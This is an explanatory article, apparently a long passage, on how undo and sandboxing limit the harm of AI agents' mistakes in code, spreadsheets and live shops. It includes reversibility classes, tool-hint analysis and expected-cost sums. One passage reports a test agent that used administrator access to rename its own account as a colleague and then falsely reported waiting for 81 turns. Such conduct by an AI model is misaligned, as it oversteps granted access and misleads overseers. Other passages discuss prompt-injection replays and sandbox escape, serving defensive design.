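# Reversibility and sandboxing for deployed AI agents: code and spreadsheets compared with live commerce

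## What undo and sandboxing mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that pursues a task by using tools to take actions such as editing files, querying databases, sending messages or changing prices. How much harm its mistakes do depends a good deal on where it works. Reversibility means that someone can undo an action afterwards. Containment concerns how far the action's effects can spread, which engineers usually limit with a sandbox, a separate place to work with restricted access to files, networks and credentials. Both matter most when an agent works by trial and error, taking actions with uncertain results to learn which one works.

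Suppose someone asks an agent to lower a figure from 48.00 to 45.00, and the agent writes 4.50.

In the first version of the story the figure is a default price in a settings file, and the agent is working on a branch, a line of work in a code repository that leaves the main version alone until someone merges it. A test fails after a few minutes, or a reviewer reads the change and sees the slip. Even if nobody notices for an hour, one command returns the file to its last saved version. The mistake has cost some computing time and a little of the reviewer's attention. (This assumes that no automatic process has put the branch into service in the meantime.)

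If the figure is instead in a budget spreadsheet that a department shares, the totals change at once. Twenty minutes later a colleague sees unexpected room in the budget and adds two lines of spending, and after forty minutes the head of department copies the new total into an email to finance. When someone spots the slip at the end of the hour, the version history still holds the old sheet, but restoring it would delete the colleague's two lines. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, reproduced this problem with small text files. Restoring a saved copy brought back the starting text every time, but it destroyed the later work in both scenarios where another writer had since changed the file. Merging the versions kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to sort out. So in the budget, a person has to correct the one cell by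 hand, ask the colleague whether the new lines still make sense, and write to finance because the email has already been sent.

Customers can act on a wrong price in a live shop before anyone corrects it. On 12 December 2014, between 7pm and 8pm, a repricing tool called RepricerExpress, which was ordinary software rather than an AI agent, cut the prices of third-party sellers' goods on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). Correcting the prices did not undo the orders already placed. One games retailer had already shipped £10,990.78 of goods. Another seller, whose estimate appears in MCV's *Amazon sellers hit by 1p sales glitch*, had 1,600 orders before hearing of the problem, and Amazon had marked about £30,000 of stock as dispatched, so those orders could not be cancelled. Amazon told City A.M. that it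 had cancelled the "vast majority" of orders but could do nothing about those already shipped or charged. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) cites a message board where a 
seller reported that cancellation had still worked for orders not due for urgent shipping. The undo window, the time during which someone can still reverse an action or make it good, apparently closed sooner for faster deliveries.

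### How an agent acts

The same kind of agent loop produced the same mistake in all three places. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user's goal goes into a prompt with instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, which is one action such as running a command or editing a file. The surrounding software performs the action and adds the result to the prompt, which the model reads before responding again. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another tool, which can take hundreds of calls.

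Trial and error is built into this cycle because the model sees what an action did only afterward. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, gives the example of fixing failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and edits the relevant files, and runs the tests again. If the second run shows that the edit was wrong, the agent tries something else, but each failed attempt has already changed something real, even if only a file.

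The environment is everything that the agent's tool calls can read or change. The model only produces text, and the harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the tool calls. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* lists managing context, tool use, prompts, state and control flow as the harness's jobs, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds scheduling checks and recovery. Usage is loose (Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" almost interchangeably), but distinguishing the model from the harness is useful because the harness can stop after the model requests an action and before carrying it out.

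Permissions apply at that moment. A permission is a rule that determines whether a tool call runs at once, waits for a person's approval, or does not run at all. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness requires approval before every file edit and shell command. Another mode allows file edits without approval but still requires it for most commands. These rules don't depend on the model interpreting its task correctly. Claude Code also has an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky, but its ratings are predictions and can be wrong.

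How much an agent may do alone is a choice somebody makes, and the model's capability does not settle it by itself. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a highly capable agent can still be required to consult its user before each action, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-scoped job.

### Containing an effect and taking it back

Permissions control whether a tool call runs, and a sandbox limits what the call can reach while running. In *Sandboxing*, Osmani compares sandboxing to giving a new intern a test environment instead of full access to the production servers. The agent can break things in the sandbox, and a person reviews the result before merging it into the real system.

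*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that a sandbox works only if all the relevant effects pass through it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls for limits on both files and network connections, because an agent that an attacker has taken over could otherwise send out secret keys through an open network or use an open file system to escape the sandbox. In common products, some effects often bypass the sandbox. The one that Bolin describes covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools that a user connects from outside, typically through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking agents to other services, have to supply their own safeguards. An agent in a well-sealed sandbox could therefore still use a connection to a shop's price list to put 4.50 on a live product page. That change would be an external effect, a result that has left the sandbox and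 reached other people or systems.

Undoing an effect requires the earlier state, which usually comes from a snapshot, a copy saved so that it can be restored later. Undo and sandboxing can each exist without the other, but people confuse them, partly because coding tools provide both in one package. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that turns plain language into commands, uses its sandbox both to limit damage while the code runs and to let the user undo the operation afterwards. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build agents, defines a sandbox as a boundary on what an agent can read and write, and also credits it with making rollback feasible.

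A sandbox can contain an agent's actions without making them reversible. Suppose Claude Code runs in a container with no open network access and one writable project folder, and it deletes a directory of survey data with a shell command. The sandbox limits the damage to that folder, but Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* warns that an agent can still change whatever the user has left writable. The product's rewind feature can't restore the data because, according to Anthropic's notes on checkpoints, it saves only files that the agent changes through its editing tools, which excludes deletions by shell command. Unless the data was also in version control or a backup, it is lost even though the sandbox worked as intended.

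A live document with full version history is the opposite case. Any editor can bring back any earlier version, and nothing limits where a wrong figure goes in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi, who sort agent actions into five classes of reversibility, set three requirements for exact restoration:

- A record of the earlier state exists in full.
- Whoever has to restore it can already do so without anyone else's help.
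- No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Version history meets the first requirement, and an editor's access rights meet the second. Whether the third is met depends on who was reading. In Waghmare and Sufi's example, everyone who read a public message may still know what it said after it is deleted.

Sandboxes and backups therefore protect against different problems. The code branch in the opening example had both protections. The price list had neither, since buyers could see the wrong price at once and restoring the old price would not undo their orders.

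### What the agent remembers and what has happened

"Rolling back the agent" is ambiguous for a similar reason. It can mean restoring the agent's own state, which is its context (the text the model reads) and any notes it keeps, or restoring the state of the world that its actions have changed. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) observe in *Revisable by Design* that the agent's state is only data, so cutting the context back to an earlier point always works, while the world can be restored only as far as each action allows.

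In a pure question-answering task, the context is the only state, so backtracking takes almost no work. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a coding agent that deletes files and installs packages, whose effects stay on the disk even if the conversation is erased. The DeltaBox system saves and restores the sandbox's files and running programs together, but it can't undo effects outside the sandbox. Reversing a write to a remote database, for example, requires some action on the remote side. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that has rented a cloud server when a later check fails. Restoring local files leaves the server running, so the rollback has to include a separate instruction to shut it down.

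Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company that shows the difference between restoring an agent's context and undoing its actions. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's context to the point before the renaming would have removed the false belief that Alex had received the question, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

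Restoring only the agent can make matters worse. If its context is reset to a point before it made a payment, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. Conventional software guards against this by attaching the same identifying key to a repeated request, so the receiver can discard the duplicate. But a model writes each request anew, so the second may not match the first. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, identifies repeated payments and revived permissions as results of this kind of recovery. It found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

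Restoring an agent's earlier state may not fix a failure, even when no outside system is involved. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assess 95 failed runs, nearly all of which changed nothing outside the agents' own workspace. It judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have run into it again. No human checked a sample of these judgments, so the proportions are rough. The explanation is still plausible, and it means that a rollback useful for trial and error restores the environment but keeps the agent's memory of what went wrong. Claude Code's rewind menu has a separate option for this, which reverts the code and keeps the conversation.

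### The claim, and why coding can mislead

If learning by trial means making mistakes and recovering from them, then an agent should be allowed less trial and error in environments where less can be undone. Zhai and colleagues defend a similar claim, that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", for cases where a user changes the instructions halfway through a job. Their proof follows almost directly from their definitions (an action with no remedy has a permanent effect), so it cannot show how often the limit matters in practice. It does show that the limit depends on the available actions, however good the planner is. Better tools can relax the limit, for instance by adding a cancel function or postponing the irreversible step.

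The claim needs at least one qualification if it is to serve as a rule for permissions. Waghmare and Sufi caution that reversibility is no substitute for judging severity. A customer may get a full refund but have gone without medicine in the meantime, while selling a single mug at a tenth of its price is irreversible but hardly matters. Some experiments may still be acceptable in an environment with little undo, if each one is small enough. Rehearsing on a copy might also replace some live experiments, to the extent that the copy behaves like the original.

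This tension shows least in coding, where agents first came into wide use. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls, and only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. Haldar's *Coding Agents Are Outliers* gives several reasons for the early success. Code runs or fails, and tests show which within moments. Programmers have documented their working habits online in great detail, which gave the models plenty to learn from. The people who build the models are also programmers, who use the agents daily and run into their faults themselves.

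Haldar writes mostly about feedback and mentions version control only as something the models have learned about. But version control also let an agent fail ten times on the way to a working change without leaving anything to clean up. A company that has watched an agent work this way in its repository may give it the same freedom with advertising or prices, where restoring a saved copy doesn't undo the effects that matter and feedback is slower. In marketing, Haldar notes, success is measured by customer engagement months later.

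## Sorting an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them

A company that has watched an agent work safely in its repository still has to sort the agent's actions in other systems by individual tool call, rather than rate each system as safe or unsafe. One job usually mixes calls that are easy to undo with calls that aren't. An agent that reprices a product might read last month's sales, edit a draft price list, publish the list and email the customers who were watching the item. Reading the sales changes nothing, and the company can reverse the edit to the draft. Once the list is public and the emails are sent, restoring the old list undoes very little.

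### Questions to ask of each tool call

Six questions, which cover the three requirements for exact restoration, are enough to sort most tool calls. They are about what the call will do if it works exactly as the agent requested, since tool malfunctions are a separate problem.

1. What does the call change, including anything that other software does in response?
2. Does a full record of the earlier state exist?
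3. Can the agent write that state back itself, with the access it already has?
4. Has an outsider seen the change or acted on it, or could one do so before the undo?
5. How long does the undo remain available?
6. What does the undo cost, and does anyone know the figure in advance?

It is easy to leave things off the list of what a call changed. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, describes a familiar case in which engineers roll back a bad configuration change. The rollback restores the old configuration but doesn't fix the ten minutes of bad data that have already gone through the system, so the list should include that data too.

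The agent's own access matters because a restore that only an administrator can perform depends on reaching the administrator in time. A saved copy is useful only until the system discards it. Nobody can sensibly approve the risk of an action without knowing beforehand what correcting it will take.

### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi base their five Reversibility Classes on questions much like these. The examples in the table illustrate their definitions but do not come from their study.

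| Class | What recovery takes | Code | Spreadsheets | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Read a source file | Read a range of cells | Look up a stock level |
| R1, restorable | The agent writes back a complete saved state that no outsider has seen change | Edit a file on a private branch | Change a cell in a private sheet with version history | Edit an unpublished product description |
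| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable result at a limited, knowable cost | Rent a test server by the hour, then shut it down | Correct a figure that teammates have already used, and tell them | Cancel a supplier order for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Take a shared test service offline | Remove a colleague's access to a sheet | Send stock to the wrong warehouse |
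| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Publish a secret key in a public repository | Email the salary sheet to a client | Email a wrong offer to every customer |

Under the suggested rules, the agent acts alone on R0, and on R1 it acts and then notifies someone. On R2 it asks first or spends from a budget someone approved earlier. It asks every time on R3 and never performs an R4 action on its own authority, though a person may authorise one. If a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class, and a call the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4.

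R1 matches the ordinary idea of a reversible action and R2 that of a compensable one, but R3 is more varied. It includes actions that an administrator could reverse exactly but the agent could not reverse alone. As a matter of policy, it also includes changes to access rights, credentials, availability or physical state, however quickly someone could fix them. Other schemes classify actions differently. Zhai and colleagues use four classes, *Task-State Governance* (2026) uses three, and *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. The five-class version adds a distinction between recovery that the agent can carry out at a known cost and recovery that needs somebody else.

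An operator can sometimes move a call down to R1 by adding a backup. The operator must specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy, and the system must confirm that the copy exists before the call runs. If the save fails, the call returns to its original class. A backup cannot lower the class of a disclosure, because restoring a copy does not undo what people have already read.

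Waghmare and Sufi's registry, which they drafted with AI assistance, assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 servers (programs that offer tools to agents). Of these, 333 are in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, 31 are in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3, and 115 in R4, the class with no recovery. R4 therefore contains more than half of the tools that change anything. These are draft judgments about a chosen set of tools, and they don't measure how often deployed agents take irreversible actions.

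### When the name of the tool misleads

Suppose an agent publishes a post that mentions an unannounced price and deletes it two minutes later. The deletion needed no help and cost nothing, and the page looks as it did before. The post is still R4 because Waghmare and Sufi place any intended delivery of content to outsiders there, even when the sender can delete the stored message. Someone may have saved a copy or made a decision because of it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, describe the same problem when a buyer withdraws an offer that a supplier has already acted on. The withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier did. The only remedy they see is to control who can observe a change before it is final.

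Waghmare and Sufi's convention treats incidental side effects more leniently. Closing a task in a project tracker may email everyone who follows it, but the email is incidental, so the class depends on whether the agent can reopen the task. They concede that this boundary needs clearer guidance. It is especially awkward for live prices, because showing the price to shoppers is the purpose of the change. A strict reading therefore puts even a one-penny correction in R4, the same class as the leaked salary sheet.

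A database query that looks read-only can make a change that a rollback won't undo. Queries that begin with SELECT normally only read data, but in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, `SELECT setval('myseq', 42)` resets a counter of the kind used to number new rows. According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, other transactions see the new value immediately, and rolling back the transaction that set it does not undo it. A related function, `nextval`, uses up a number each time it runs, and a rollback doesn't return the number. A gap in the numbering rarely matters, but a counter set too low can produce a number that an existing row already has.

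A filter that searches for words like DELETE or UPDATE would let both queries through. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend lowering a query's class only when it matches a specific form known to be safe. Database privileges give firmer protection. PostgreSQL requires the UPDATE privilege on the counter for `setval` and either USAGE or UPDATE for `nextval`, so an account with only SELECT rights can't use either function, however the query is written.

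Closing a browser tab can destroy an hour's writing, even though it changes nothing on any server. Waghmare and Sufi tested which unsaved drafts came back in three browsers, using forms on their own machine. When they used the browser's command to reopen a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored the exact text of a plain text box, but Safari returned an empty box. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. If the page saved a local copy after every change, all three recovered the full text, even when the researchers simply opened the address again. In Chromium and Firefox, the local copy survived a restart with the same user profile but was missing under a separate one, so it may not help an agent whose browser starts with a new profile each time.

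Safari ran in its ordinary desktop window and the other two browsers ran without one, so the browsers themselves may not explain all of the difference. The registry lists closing a tab as R3 and a reviewer rated it R4, but neither label fits every page. An operator who wants to treat it as R1 would have to show that the draft returns in the browser and on the site the agent uses.

### Undo after somebody else has been at work

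An undo can return everything to its starting state and still do damage. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a text file erased a colleague's later work. The experiment tested each of three recovery methods on every combination of four files and four situations. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. It kept the colleague's work in all eight cases where there was any, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

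Waghmare and Sufi found a worse version of the same damage in Git, the version control system that most programmers use. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) is to step the branch back by one. That worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a contributor had added another commit afterwards, it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on disk. The undo also failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge, because it restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. The registry lists `git_commit` as R1, and they treat these failures as evidence that the label needs a condition.

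The database tests used SQLite, a small database that keeps everything in one file. When the agent created a table and a colleague then added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to exactly how it had looked before the agent acted, but also deleted the colleague's row. When the agent changed a value, a rollback could not undo the change because the tool had made it permanent before returning a result. Saving the old value beforehand and restoring it only if the row had not changed again did work. This restored the right value when the colleague had edited a different row, and did nothing when the colleague had edited the same one.

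So a recovery test has to check that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there. The Git and SQLite tests covered 16 situations with six tools, each with two pieces of text, and repeating the full set gave the same results. Waghmare and Sufi picked the situations to test particular claims, so an operator can't use the results to estimate how often undo fails in general. The writers in these tests also took turns, whereas two people may type in a shared spreadsheet at the same time.

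### The hints that tools carry

Few operators will test recovery for every tool they connect, and a reliable label on each tool would save them the trouble. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does have labels, which it calls hints. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a reference for programmers, defines four that bear on risk, each with a yes-or-no value:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool does not modify its environment.
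- `destructiveHint` means that the tool may make destructive changes, while a "no" means that it only adds things.
- `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect.
- `openWorldHint` means that the tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does.

A tool without hints is treated as the worst case on all four. In a post on the hints, the Model Context Protocol team (2026) suggests that the host (the application in which the agent runs) might skip confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. But whoever runs the server writes the hints, and nothing prevents them from marking a tool that deletes files as read-only. Hosts are supposed to distrust hints from any server they have no other reason to trust, and the team advises relying on sandboxes and network controls for real guarantees.

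Even accurate hints don't show whether an action can be undone. A tool that emails customers doesn't delete or overwrite anything, so its developer can correctly mark it as non-destructive, although nobody can take the email back. A tool that overwrites a file is destructive even if a saved copy makes the change easy to reverse. Idempotence means that repeating a call has no further effect. An agent that loses its connection and doesn't know whether a payment went through can therefore retry safely, but idempotence doesn't help it get the money back.

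Compensation fits the hints even less well because it connects two calls. To refund a mistaken charge, the agent needs to know which tool issues refunds, how to identify the charge to that tool, how long a refund remains possible, what fees are lost, and how to tell whether the refund succeeded. A yes-or-no label on the charging tool cannot convey any of this. Trofimov and Novikov identified what an interface must provide to prevent each of eight kinds of inconsistency in outside effects, and they found that the hints could not fully express any of these requirements. The hints provide nothing for compensation. A developer can still explain the refund procedure in the tool's description, but whoever relies on it then has to learn each tool's procedure separately.

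The hints are also sparse. Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 tools on servers they could reach in July 2026. A destructive hint means something only on a tool that isn't read-only. Only 12.9% of the tools had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% had one marking them as destructive. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, examined 41 open-source hosts and developer kits that receive these hints, and found that a destructive hint changed nothing by default in 39 of them.

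Waghmare and Sufi measured what is lost by relying on hints alone. They used a simple rule to convert the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that deal with outside parties became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if they were destructive and R1 if not. For the 481 tools whose hints they could verify, the result differed from the registry in 118 cases. The hint-based class was higher in 85 of these and lower in 33. By the registry's standard, the rule misclassified all 13 comparable R2 tools, since no combination of hints leads to R2. If an operator requires approval from R2 upwards, relying on the hints would remove approval for 20 tools that need it according to the registry and add it for 41 that don't.

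The changelog for the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no change to the hints, but they may improve. A Model Context Protocol interest group is considering six proposals for new or modified hints, and its work includes assessing whether the current four are adequate.

### How far the classes themselves can be trusted

All of these comparisons treat the registry as the standard, but the registry is uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries, rated 148 and left two undecided for lack of evidence. Only 75 of the ratings matched the registry, while 67 put the tool in a higher class and six put it in a lower one.

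The disagreement was concentrated in the middle. Sufi confirmed 28 of the 34 tools in R0 and 30 of the 34 in R4. Of the 31 tools in R1, Sufi confirmed one and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. This is awkward because R1 is the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Part of the reason seems to be that an R1 rating depends on workplace facts missing from a tool's description, such as who else can see the file and who has the right to restore it. An operator who knows those facts could settle many of these cases, and should probably record them next to each R1 label so that others can check them.

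The exact match rate deserves little weight because Sufi is a co-author of the paper and, for 139 of the ratings, approved an AI system's proposals in batches. At least one proposal mistakenly treated a tool for searching a web page as harmless, missing an option that writes the results to a file. The software that applies the rules passed all 738 checks of its behaviour, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks can't show that the rules are right.

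They also tested whether a gate based on the classes would stop the right actions. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, from two public collections of agent tests, and marked every point where a given rule would have required approval. In 949 of the runs, the testers had planted hostile instructions in the material the agent read. No agent paused for approval during these runs, so nobody knows what a person would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

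The simplest rule allowed read calls and required approval for write calls. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard used the classes and also checked for leaks. Once the agent had read any data, the guard treated every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list.

The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them. The guard would have required approval for that action in all 29, and the read/write rule in 18. The difference came entirely from web visits, which the guard treated as a possible way of sending data out. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard's figure fell to 18. On this measure, the classes did better than the read/write rule only when the guard took into account that reading can also disclose data.

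The guard also didn't reduce interruptions. Across the 1,209 harmless runs, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the read/write rule, or about 1.6 times per run for each. A budget for R2 actions might have lowered that number, but the replay didn't include one. Saved copies barely reduced interruptions either. In a simulation, 15 of 59 additions to files qualified as restorable, and dropping the approval for those removed one request from the harmless runs and 14 from the runs under attack.

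### Reversibility is not severity

The one-penny price correction and the leaked salary sheet both fall in R4, although the leak matters far more. The classes don't record severity, so it has to be judged separately.

| | Little harm if it stands | Great harm if it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | A typing error in a private draft | Every price set to 1p in a draft list that goes live on Monday |
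| Impossible to undo | A misspelt name in a thank-you email | Customers' medical details on a public page |

The misspelt name in the thank-you email can't be undone, but it does little harm. A policy based only on reversibility would require a person to approve every thank-you email, and people who approve trivial actions all day are likely to stop reading them. The mistake in the draft price list could do severe harm, although one command can undo it until Monday morning. Preventing that harm depends entirely on someone noticing before then and on the command working. If an undo works 99 times in 100 and the mistake would otherwise cost £1 million, each such mistake costs £10,000 on average, far more than the misspelling. A severe action therefore needs a tested undo and somebody watching, even when it qualifies as R1.

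Severity alone isn't a sufficient guide either. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, requiring approval only for high-severity actions led to far fewer requests in the harmless runs, 1,087 in all, but it covered only nine of the 29 attack actions.

Companies often use price as a stand-in for both, letting the agent act alone below a certain amount. TinyFish acknowledges that price tends to track reversibility where return windows, cancellation terms and dispute rights exist. But those protections apply to purchases, and much of what an agent does is communication. In the United States, a traveller who books directly with an airline more than a week before departure has 24 hours to cancel without penalty, whatever the fare, while Gmail users have at most 30 seconds to stop an email, even though it is free to send.

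Price is no better at measuring harm, because the harm often falls on someone who isn't party to the payment, or occurs where there is no payment. Dataiku, which sells software for governing AI systems, gives the example of a refused loan. The refusal costs the lender almost nothing and can be reversed later, but by then the applicant may have missed the chance of a home. TinyFish compares a $4,000 hotel booking with free cancellation until Thursday to a $4 automated reply that confirms availability to the wrong vendor. A rule that requires approval above $100 would hold up the cancellable booking and let the reply go out.

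## Working out how much trial and error an environment can bear

A spending limit gives the wrong result for the hotel booking and the misdirected reply because it ignores how likely someone is to catch a mistake and what happens if nobody does. An operator can use both to estimate roughly the average harm from each attempt.

### The expected cost of one try

Suppose an agent tries something and the try is wrong with probability p. With probability r, someone notices the error and undoes it in time, at a cost u. Otherwise the error stands and causes a loss L. Weighting each cost by its probability gives:

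expected cost of one try = p × [r × u + (1 − r) × L]

The cost u should include any harm done before the undo, such as two orders that a shop honours at the wrong price. The formula leaves out the benefit of a successful try and the cost of running the agent. The figures below are invented.

| Try | p | r | u | L | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change on a code branch | 0.2 | 0.99 | $0.10 | $50 | $0.12 |
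| Live price change | 0.2 | 0.6 | $20 | $500 | $42.40 |
| Live price, half as many errors | 0.1 | 0.6 | $20 | $500 | $21.20 |
| Live price, better recovery | 0.2 | 0.99 | $20 | $500 | $4.96 |
| Live price, loss capped at $50 | 0.2 | 0.6 | $20 | $50 | $6.40 |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in the code branch and the live shop, but each attempt in the shop costs about 350 times as much. Halving the error rate only halves that cost. Better recovery lowers it to $4.96, and the error rate would have to fall from 20% to about 2.3% to match that. Capping the loss lowers the cost nearly as much and may be easier to arrange.

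Even on the code branch, about $0.10 of the $0.12 comes from the one error in a hundred that isn't caught. If r fell from 0.99 to 0.9, perhaps because the tests covered less of the code, each try would cost about $1.02.

A company that can afford to lose $500 a month on experiments could pay for more than 4,000 tries on the branch but only about 12 live price changes, or about 100 with the better recovery. A $42.40 price experiment makes sense only if the company expects to gain more than $42.40 from it, including the value of what it learns.

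Of the four inputs, r is probably the easiest to overestimate. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. Someone has to notice the error while it can still be undone, and the undo has to work. If staff notice 70% of wrong prices in time and the correction works in 90% of those cases, r is 0.63.

One way to measure r is to plant harmless errors and count how many the staff find and reverse in time. Showing that r is high takes many of these drills. Thirty successes in a row are quite compatible with an r of 0.95, and it takes about 300 without a failure to show with 95% confidence that r is at least 0.99.

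### How rare errors add up

The average loss doesn't show how bad a single month could be. In the hypothetical shop, each price change has an 8% chance of an error that nobody undoes in time. Over 12 changes, there is about a one-in-four chance of two or more such errors, which would cost at least $1,000, twice the budget. A large retailer could absorb this and rely on the average, but if a single loss could close the business, the owner needs to know the chance that it ever happens.

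The chance of at least one irreversible error grows quickly with the number of actions. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing one, the overall chance is about 10% after 100 actions and about 63% after 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000). Keeping it below 1% over 1,000 actions requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 actions.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use a version of this calculation that doesn't require independence. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, given that none has happened so far. If the conditional risk of catastrophe is 0.1% at every step, the answer is still 63%.

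A 0.1% rate averaged over a log of past actions is less informative, because an agent's errors tend to come in groups. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes an agent that makes an unverified assumption at step two and builds every later step on it. Suppose each wrong assumption spoils ten actions in a row. At the same average error rate, the chance of any error in 1,000 actions drops from 63% to about 10%, but an error now means ten bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is one in both cases, so an operator can't tell from the average alone which pattern to prepare for.

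Most actions can't cause an irreversible error, so it helps to count those that can. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, or eight in every 1,000. If the agent had a 5% chance of getting each of those eight wrong (an invented figure), the chance of at least one irreversible mistake would be about 34%. Asking a person about eight actions is also much less work than asking about 1,000, provided the harness can identify the eight.

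### Why learning guarantees usually assume that errors are recoverable

Researchers often evaluate learning algorithms by their regret, the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward a reference policy would have collected. A typical guarantee is that average regret per step approaches zero over time. An agent can meet this standard after any number of early disasters, as long as it can make up for them later. Many algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour and keep what works.

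*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. If the agent never tries an unknown action, it may miss Heaven, but if it tries one, it may be stuck in Hell. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions.

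Researchers usually assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Some reset it periodically, and others assume that it can get from any situation to any other. A less obvious approach is to judge the agent only on how well it acts in whatever situation it has reached. By that standard, an agent trapped in a terrible situation is acting perfectly if no available action would improve it. A code branch comes close to satisfying the reset assumption, but a shop whose customers have received a wrong offer doesn't, so guarantees that depend on resets don't apply to it.

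### Earlier ideas about irreversible choices

The economists Arrow and Fisher made a related point in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that delaying an irreversible choice, such as developing a piece of land, has value if better information may arrive.

Suppose a shop's agent can place a supplier order that will earn $300 if demand holds up, which has a 60% chance, and lose $400 if it doesn't (invented figures again). If the order can't be cancelled, placing it now earns $20 on average. Waiting a week costs $30, but the shop will then know the demand and can skip a bad order, so waiting earns $150 on average. If the supplier allows cancellation within the week for $20, ordering now earns $172 on average, so the shop has no reason to wait. An agent that compares only the profit and loss of ordering today would place the order whether or not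 it could be cancelled.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) let an agent explore only where it could probably still get back. In *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2017), the agent learned to return to its starting position and asked for outside help when it failed. Krakovna and colleagues, in work on relative reachability (2018), penalised an agent for making situations harder to reach than if it had done nothing. An agent that breaks a vase is penalised because it can't get back to a world with an intact vase.

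Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots that could get stuck, for instance by pushing an object off a table. The robots learned to predict which situations they couldn't recover from, and called for a person when they seemed to be in one. Every step after a point of no return is also unrecoverable, so a person labelling a run for training can find that point by checking the middle step and repeatedly halving the range that remains. This takes about 14 checks for a run of 10,000 steps. On difficult manipulation tasks, the robots needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps.

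Those robots still had to make irreversible mistakes to learn to recognize them. That was acceptable because a person could put the object back on the table, but it would not be acceptable for an agent to publish customer records to learn which ones it must keep private.

### Learning from a mentor instead of from mistakes

An agent that can ask for help may be able to avoid the mistake altogether. In a 2025 model by Plaut and colleagues, the agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were, so it gets feedback only by asking. The aim is to be almost as safe as the mentor over the whole run, while asking at a rate that falls towards zero.

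Their first result is that an agent whose question rate falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually in the worst case, even if the mentor never makes a mistake. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right answer in one doesn't help with the others. If the agent asks too few questions, it never asks about most sections and has to guess in them. It guesses wrong about half the time, and the losses add up.

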